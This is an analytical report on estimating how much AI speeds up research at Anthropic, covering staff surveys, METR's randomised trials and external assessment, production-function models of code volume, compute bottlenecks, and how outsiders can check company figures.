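Anthropic thinks its survey respondents somewhat overestimated how much AI helped them. It says many may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate AI's help. Anthropic doesn't give a corrected number, but it finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

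In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Few respondents can have used the model for long when they answered the March poll, which came before its release in April.

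Even taking the answer of four at face value, Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. That is far more than either Kwa or Cotra estimates.

The published views of OpenAI researchers come from interviews. The Rundown AI reported their mixed comments on Codex's ideas and judgment, but these comments can't be converted into a multiplier.

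### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR ran the best-known test of such impressions, a randomised controlled trial, between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew. They described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers recorded how long each task took. Without random assignment, they might have used AI mainly on the easier tasks, which would have made working with AI look faster than it was.

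In an update on this work, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

Anthropic argues that its staff may do better because they choose which work to give Claude. The conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large codebases and work that depends on unwritten knowledge, closely match the tasks Anthropic's engineers said they kept for themselves. This is a fair point about how well the result generalises, but METR's developers could also choose to work by hand on tasks where AI was allowed. The slowdown suggests that they often couldn't tell when AI would slow them down.

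Correcting the Anthropic poll for the gap between belief and measurement gives very different results depending on the method. Producing four times the output in the same time means that each piece of work takes 25% as long. METR's developers underestimated their time by about 40 percentage points, and adding those 40 points gives 65%, or an uplift of about 1.5. Alternatively, the developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and dividing four by 1.5 gives an uplift of about 2.7. The trial doesn't show which correction is right for different people using much better models a year later.

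The slowdown result is out of date. It measured the effect of AI tools from early 2025, and METR believes that developers were probably getting more speedup by early 2026. But it still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

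| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data alone don't show that AI saved time. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

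Among the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A few such tasks can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two large tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

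The tasks that developers did submit also caused measurement problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too, for instance in how many tests the developer wrote.

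METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI, who are probably most like the staff of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this way of running a trial is "now unreliable".

### Faster work on less valuable tasks

Even an accurate measurement of speed can overstate how much AI helps, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document always takes an hour. A code change takes five hours by hand but one hour with AI. Before AI, the engineer finishes four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. With AI, the engineer still splits the day equally and finishes four documents and four code changes.

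| What is compared | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| Time to do the new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 times |
| Value of a day's work | 1.8 | 4 | 2.2 times |

METR calculates value here as the square root of documents multiplied by code changes, so a large number of one is worth little without the other. An engineer who thinks about today's workload could truthfully report a threefold speedup, although the day's work is only 2.2 times as valuable. Measuring the speedup only on the old workload understates the gain, because it ignores the benefit of shifting effort towards what AI does well. The gain in value lies between the two measures if people judge correctly how much AI helps with each task and spend their time accordingly, but METR's own trial gives reason to doubt that they always do.

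The worst distortion comes from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them cheap. Imagine an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI, when doing so by hand would have taken 30 times as long. Even if AI has no effect on the rest of the week's work, the average speedup is 3.9:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

The website may be nice to have, but the academic is not doing nearly four times as much research.

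METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. In one question, respondents estimated how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimated gain was 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording, and 3 times for speed.

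Anthropic's March poll asked about projects that people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks and estimate how long those would take by hand. If so, the median of four is closer to a measure of speed than of value.

METR's survey also has several problems. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Respondents put AI's value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial found a slowdown around that time, though among different people. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

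In July, METR again urged great caution about both its own figure of about two and Anthropic's of about four. It recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work.

### The 16-person survey in Anthropic's risk report

Most of the errors so far make AI look more useful than it is. A survey can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more worrying error when a company uses the answers to decide whether the model is dangerous.

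Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey.

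The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the company could not have known whether they thought the chance was zero or 45%.

METR also objected to the survey's framing. The title named the safety level at issue, and staff read at the start that the company would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people towards answers that made the model look weaker. It considered the framing and the small sample minor issues but thought the lack of finer answer options was significant.

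Five employees did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers tends to reduce the number of alarming answers, even without pressure.

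Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though the report counted that person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

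METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an option below 1% or let participants enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model.

Anthropic's next survey, for Mythos Preview, had 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with any participants, though it said it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

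### What a convincing trial inside a company would need

A company could avoid some of METR's problems because it doesn't depend on volunteers. Before anyone knew who would lose access to AI, it could list all the work a group of teams had planned for the next month. Nobody could then hold back the tasks that AI would help with most. The company would also have to count the tasks people abandoned, since leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it is.

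Assigning AI to some tasks but not others no longer works well when one person supervises several agents at once. Assigning each person to work with or without AI for a few weeks, and measuring everything they finish, would be better. Even then, people working without AI would benefit from code and tools that colleagues had made with it, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning entire teams would reduce this problem, but a company has far fewer teams than people, so chance would have more influence on the result.

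Someone would then have to judge the value of the work. Senior researchers from other teams could grade it without knowing who had used AI, although the style of an agent's code might reveal this. Both groups would also need the same amount of compute per person, or the trial would partly measure the effect of extra compute.

The trial might not need to be very large to distinguish an uplift of 4, which means that work takes 75% less time, from an uplift of 1.5, which means that it takes 33% less. If the tasks were representative, the trial could tell these apart even with an interval as wide as the one for METR's ten returning developers. Distinguishing 1.5 from 1.7 would take many more people.

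The main obstacle is lost output, which grows with the uplift from AI. If 20 researchers give up AI for ten working days and the true uplift is four, the company loses 150 researcher-days of output at its current pace. If the true uplift is 1.5, it loses about 67. Staff would also resent the trial. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

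METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. The second option stops people from choosing what to submit, but the tasks may not resemble the work that researchers would have chosen.

A company could more easily give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a few weeks before the rest. Everyone would keep the older model, so few would have reason to refuse. This would measure the improvement over the older model rather than the full effect of having AI, but a company that did it with every release could see whether each new model added more than the last. It could also report results for safety teams separately, to show whether they gain as much from new models as teams that make the models more capable.

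## Estimating research speed from code volume

Researchers do more than write code, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of the gain. If coding takes a share *β* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *g* times faster, then:

output gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *β* + *β* ÷ *g*)

Suppose a project needs 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes about 56 hours, and the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. That is already close to the limit of 2, which the researcher would reach if coding took no time. The limit is about 1.4 if coding originally takes 30% of the time, and 3.3 if it takes 70%.

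These limits may be too high, because faster coding can create other work. If someone had to spend 12 hours per project checking the agents' code, the limit of 2 would fall to 1.6. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output. Even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

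Amdahl's law also assumes that each project needs the same mix of code and other work as before. On this assumption, researchers who finish twice as many projects write twice as much code, so Anthropic's code per person could at most have doubled. Anthropic reported that it had grown eightfold by the spring of 2026. Either most of the extra code was useless, or researchers had started to put more code into each project because it was worth having. Kwa's estimate assumes the second explanation.

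### How eight times the code becomes 2.8 times the research

Economists use production functions to calculate how much a business makes from given amounts of each input. Kwa starts with the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, and treats code and all other work as the two inputs:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output is 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or √8, which is about 2.8. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and each doubling of code raises output by only about 41% because the amount of other work stays the same.

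The amount of other work stays at 1 because, with this particular function, the best split of a researcher's time between coding and everything else is the same no matter how fast coding becomes.

The result depends heavily on *β*, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The same eightfold growth gives an uplift of exactly 2 if that share was one third, 2.3 if it was 40%, and 3.5 if it was 60%. Kwa says that a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

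### What happens if code can replace other work

Sometimes code can take the place of thought. A researcher who can't decide which of twenty text mixes to test might have an agent write the scripts to test them all. But no amount of code will persuade a sceptical colleague in a meeting. To allow for different degrees of replacement, Kwa uses a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

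research output = [*β* × code^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × other work^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. At zero, code can't replace other work, so extra code adds nothing without more of everything else, as in Amdahl's law. At high values, either can largely replace the other. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where *σ* is 1.

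Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most value. If AI makes coding *g* times faster per hour, researcher uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are then:

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Outsiders don't know *g*, but have a figure for *M*. With *M* set at 8, each value of *σ* gives one value of *g* and one of *U*.

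| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When *σ* is 0.5, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers cut their coding time to about a third of what it was and spend the hours they save on other work. To produce eight times the code in that time, they must be coding 23 times faster. When *σ* is 2, extra code is much more useful, so researchers move most of their time into coding, and a speed-up of less than five times is enough to explain the eightfold increase in code.

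So if code is more valuable, AI must have sped it up less, and the two effects nearly cancel. Kwa shows how nearly with an approximation for values of *σ* close to 1:

change in ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero only when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is *e*² (about 7.4). Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that value, so the bracketed part is only 0.08 and substitutability makes almost no difference.

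This is why Kwa would rather know how much code a company produces than how much faster its coding has become. If we knew only that AI had made each hour of coding eight times as productive, the uplift could range from 2.2 at *σ* = 0.5 to 4.5 at *σ* = 2.

Kwa rules out values of *σ* below 0.5, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and researchers to hardly code any more. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its staff spend their time. If they spend about the same share of it on coding as before AI, *σ* is close to 1.

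### Longer code and less valuable code

The verbosity of AI-written code inflates Kwa's estimate. The best available evidence of how much comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished pull requests added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as a "sketchy central estimate". Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, and the square root of 4.4 is 2.1.

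| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 2.8 |
| AI-assisted code is 1.22 times as long | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| AI-assisted code is 2.57 times as long | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The trial is a weak basis for this correction because it involved few people and much older models, and because some of the extra lines may have been tests or features that improved the software.

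Kwa also argues that padding can't explain most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was probably already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa has the impression that later models are not much wordier. If AI's code is twice as long as a person's, and people kept writing as much by hand as before, AI's share of the code would have risen from 60% to 87.5% over those quarters. Without the padding, code would have grown from 1.75 to 4.5 times the old level, a 2.6-fold increase instead of a 3.2-fold one, so most of the growth would be real. But Kwa warns that code could become more bloated as researchers get too busy to read it.

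AI also probably speeds up routine code more than code in which mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on the important code is the cube root of the speed-up on routine code, for example 2.8 times against 22.6 times. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding time was routine. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

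Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The formulas already account for some of this low value, because each extra line adds less to output than the one before. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the last eighth of the code contributes only 0.18 of the total output of 2.8. A further discount makes sense only if the extra code is worth less than the formulas already assume.

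Such code has a minimum value if people choose sensibly. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to build by hand and takes one hour with AI. Someone who builds it must think it is worth at least an hour of their core work, or a twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours of that work. However, the technical workers in METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, which suggests that a lot of their extra output was of this kind.

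Wilmers and colleagues offer some evidence that Anthropic's extra code is worth keeping. The same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, so a change in who works there can't fully explain the increase. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. According to a Korean summary of the study, engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than human code. The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Code can also survive without being useful, since a diagram that nobody looks at can stay in a codebase for years.

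### Poor use of time, and who counts as a contributor

The estimate depends heavily on Kwa's assumption that researchers spend their time well. Suppose the best split is still half coding and half other work, but researchers now spend 80% of their time coding because agents have made it more fun. They would need to code only five times faster to produce eight times the code. Their other work would fall to 40% of its old level, and their output would rise to √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8, times its old level.

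A company with *σ* equal to 2 would have almost the same records, with eight times the code and people coding for about four-fifths of the day. Kwa's formula would give that company an uplift of 2.9. So even good data on how people spend their time would leave the estimate uncertain, unless someone also knew whether they were spending it well. Kwa thinks the developers' misjudgment in METR's trial came partly from inexperience with the tools, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic, but expects bad choices about time to distort the estimate more as uplift grows.

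The eightfold figure is also an average over "active contributors", which in Anthropic's chart means everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months. The average falls if salespeople begin to write small programs, which hides some of the growth, and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts such changes have affected the figure much.

What the contributors work on could matter more. If half of Anthropic's code used to be for research and half for products, and research code had grown fourfold while product code had grown twelvefold, the average would still be eightfold, but the uplift for researchers would be √4, or 2. Kwa notes that research would be accelerating less if the gains were mostly in other jobs.

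After all these corrections, Kwa still thinks coding agents alone more than double what Anthropic's researchers get done, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. There are also reasons for a higher estimate. For example, if AI speeds up the rest of a researcher's work by 30%, the uncorrected estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's post, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one number. In this early period, Rush wrote, "no single metric is going to tell us what’s going on fully". Rush also gave more weight to the limitations. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only around 2.5 times as much real code, which would mean an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

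Rush's corrections are no more extreme than the ones Kwa considers, yet they remove most of the effect. METR has also written that code production is hard to map to research productivity. The eightfold figure is good evidence that researchers get more done with AI, but it can't show on its own whether they get 1.6 or 2.8 times as much done.

### Computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt's rule for combining the two appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

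pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If researchers work twice as fast and have twice the compute for experiments, research goes twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, research goes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). Kwa's labour speed-up of 2.8 would therefore make research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Kwa uses the same rule to estimate that doubling research speed takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5.

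Kwa uses this to reconcile an uplift of more than 2 with Anthropic's lower estimate of its overall pace in April, though the company's method isn't public.

Greenblatt's post includes one more step, which Kwa leaves out. The rule covers only the discovery of better methods, and Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs. Finding better methods 1.8 times as fast would therefore speed up overall progress by about 1.5 times:

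(2/3 × 1.8) + 1/3 ≈ 1.5

On this version, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate is much higher, at roughly 40 if its survey answer of 4 is the starting point. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that estimate and believes such an uplift would far more than double the pace.

The exponents are rough. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Across that range, an uplift of 2.8 would make research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

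Estimates of how far labour can replace compute contradict each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58 using total research compute, which would mean that clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate was about zero when they instead used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, so faster researchers would gain almost nothing without more of those experiments. Greenblatt's rule implies an elasticity of 1, between the two results.

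METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In most runs, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup was probably wasteful, since the agents had constant access to powerful chips and ran many tests. But at a company whose agents behave the same way, compute would run short long before code did.

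Greenblatt's rule is also based on labour getting faster, not just more plentiful. Making every researcher work four times as fast is much more useful than hiring four times as many, because people in a larger group have to wait for each other and duplicate work. Much of Anthropic's new code comes from agents that work in parallel, which may be more like hiring more researchers than making each one faster.

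Compute has also been growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year, which would speed up research by about 1.6 times a year even without any help from AI. Tadepalli applied Greenblatt's rule to METR's findings about Anthropic and concluded that AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration once the growth in research compute is included.

### Forty-five times the code

Kwa's post came out in July 2026, before Anthropic told investors that the amount of code per engineer had grown more than 45-fold since 2024. We therefore did the calculations below ourselves, using Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas.

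| | 8 times the code | 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift (square root) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Pace of research with the same compute | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Overall pace if a third of progress comes from larger training runs | 1.5 | 2.2 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR directly assessed Anthropic's models as improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. If we follow Kwa and treat the pace of research as the overall pace, the model's estimate of 2.8 is near the top of that range. A doubling would need an uplift of only 3.5, and so about 12 times the code. Anthropic's 45-fold growth would fit if useful growth were about 3.6 times smaller than the line count suggests. If larger training runs drive a third of progress, a doubling needs 28 times the code, and useful growth would have to be only 1.6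 times smaller than the line count suggests.

Even the larger discount is plausible. It would follow if the code were 1.83 times as long as necessary and half of it were worthless. Rush had already suggested dividing the eightfold figure by about 3.

Commits provide a rough check. The Korean summary of Anthropic's employment study puts commits per engineer at 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Lines of code per person were 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025, so reaching 45 times that level required a further 18-fold increase. If the periods are comparable, the average commit became about 3.5 times as long in less than a year. The extra length could be padding, or engineers could be submitting larger pieces of useful work at once. If commits had stayed the same size, code would have grown about 13-fold since 2024, close to the 12-fold growth that corresponds to a doubling.

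The same discount gives a reasonable answer for the spring. Dividing 8 by 3.6 leaves 2.2 times the code, which the model converts to an uplift of about 1.5. This is close to Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess of 1.55 for Claude Mythos Preview, and it fits Anthropic's view at the time that the pace of progress was well short of doubling. But the discount was chosen to match METR's result, so this agreement is only weak support for the model.

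The model is also much less reliable at 45 than at 8, mainly because the two effects of substitutability no longer cancel. In Kwa's approximation, the expression in square brackets rises from 0.08 to 3.4, so the estimate is about 40 times as sensitive to *σ*.

| Elasticity *σ* | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

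The pace of research is already close to 2 at the bottom of this range, with no discount needed, and about 4 at the top. The lowest value requires odd behaviour, since researchers would be coding 550 times faster per hour but spending only 4% of their time on it. If coding still takes at least 17% of their time, the cut-off Kwa used for the spring, the uplift is at least 4.8.

Errors in the other assumptions also have a larger effect when code volume grows more. Changing the old coding share from 40% to 60% raises the uplift from 2.3 to 3.5 at eightfold growth, but from 4.6 to 9.8 at 45-fold growth. Poor choices about how to spend time probably matter more. Engineers who merge 45 times as much code can't be reading much of it, so more of it could be padding.

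Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code is also harder to defend for the autumn, when agents were monitoring training runs and analysing results. This work would raise the true uplift without adding many lines of code.

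## What outsiders can check

Anyone can redo the calculations in Kwa's model, but its eightfold and 45-fold inputs come from Anthropic. How thoroughly an outsider can check such figures depends on how the company released them. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of check | What it could catch | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in an interview | A contradiction with other statements | Often |
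| Company post that explains its methods | Changing definitions, and figures that don't fit together | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Securities filing | A false figure that matters to investors, if someone sues or the regulator objects | Yes, at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| High-access assessment | A public statement that leaves out what the company knows | Yes, at Anthropic from August to October 2026 |
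| Audit of raw logs | Code credited to the wrong author | Apparently not, for any frontier AI company's code share |

### Remarks, posts and filings

Outsiders can check an interview remark only against other information. Redwood Research did this with Amodei's 90% figure and had to rely partly on private conversations. A post that explains its methods gives readers more information to check its figures. For example, outsiders could reconcile "90%-plus" with "more than 80%" for the same month only because of Anthropic's footnote about scripts.

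Readers can find only the errors that show up in the text. Tom's Hardware described the figures in Anthropic's June report as "self-reported and unaudited". If the company's software had wrongly credited one in ten human-written lines to Claude, the report would have looked just as consistent.

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement was wrong about a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas investors who relied on a podcast would normally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's lawyers and bankers therefore had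 good reason to ask where "more than 90%" came from before it went into the prospectus.

But the law covers only facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. A court might well decide that the difference between 88% and 90% of code would not matter. The 45-fold growth is more likely to matter, because Anthropic offered it as evidence that Claude makes its employees more productive. Accountants audit the financial statements in a prospectus, but not the number of lines of code.

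The threat of a lawsuit can also make a filing vaguer. A cautious lawyer might prefer a loose term like "code contributions" because a statement about them is hard to prove false when nobody has defined a contribution. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to explain such a term. They publish the correspondence some weeks after the registration takes effect, so outsiders may eventually learn whether the staff asked.

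### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment went much deeper than any of these. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from different stages of training, the company's analyses of how much AI speeds it up, and forecasts for a future model.

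METR's access had limits. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, but it still got more access than it had expected.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, because doing so may make that company and others less willing to give it access again.

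### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible.

The published part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR plotted the scores against time and found that the slope was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before.

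The models' dates matter as much as their scores. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, so it could include models the company never released. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer internal models made that argument harder to believe and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

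But the index alone can't settle the question. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

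Progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast. And many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, meaning the best models already answer nearly everything correctly and have little room to show improvement.

News coverage mostly left out these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

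### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase in pace. If that is right and the pace doubled, other changes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7.

METR had less evidence about what caused the pace than about the pace itself. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli, an outsider, estimated AI's contribution at less than half.

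METR also saw informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. The average answer in October was that Anthropic's strongest internal model sped up people's own work roughly 12-fold. METR gave this very little weight, which seems right given its criticism of surveys and its own trial.

The published estimate doesn't depend on the AI-written share of code or the number of agents. The index contains only benchmark scores, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Brinsa mentions either figure among METR's reasons. METR did see data on AI usage, which may have influenced its guess of 80%, and some of the redacted evidence may involve these figures. But the most thorough outside study of the question started from the models' abilities rather than the amount of code AI had written.

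METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the ratings by Anthropic's own judge, which classed none of the company's August work as fully autonomous. It is only partial confirmation, because METR did not rate the tasks itself.

### What Anthropic removed

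METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to list the subjects of the redacted material, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods using the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The public knows that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but not which bottlenecks it examined. This matters more because METR writes that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

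Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, gave much the same reason on X, in a post that Brinsa quotes from AP's report. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

This is a plausible reason for hiding the details of bottlenecks or better training methods. It is less convincing for summary figures, since knowing how fast a rival is improving does not tell a company how to catch up. (It might tell the company to spend more.)

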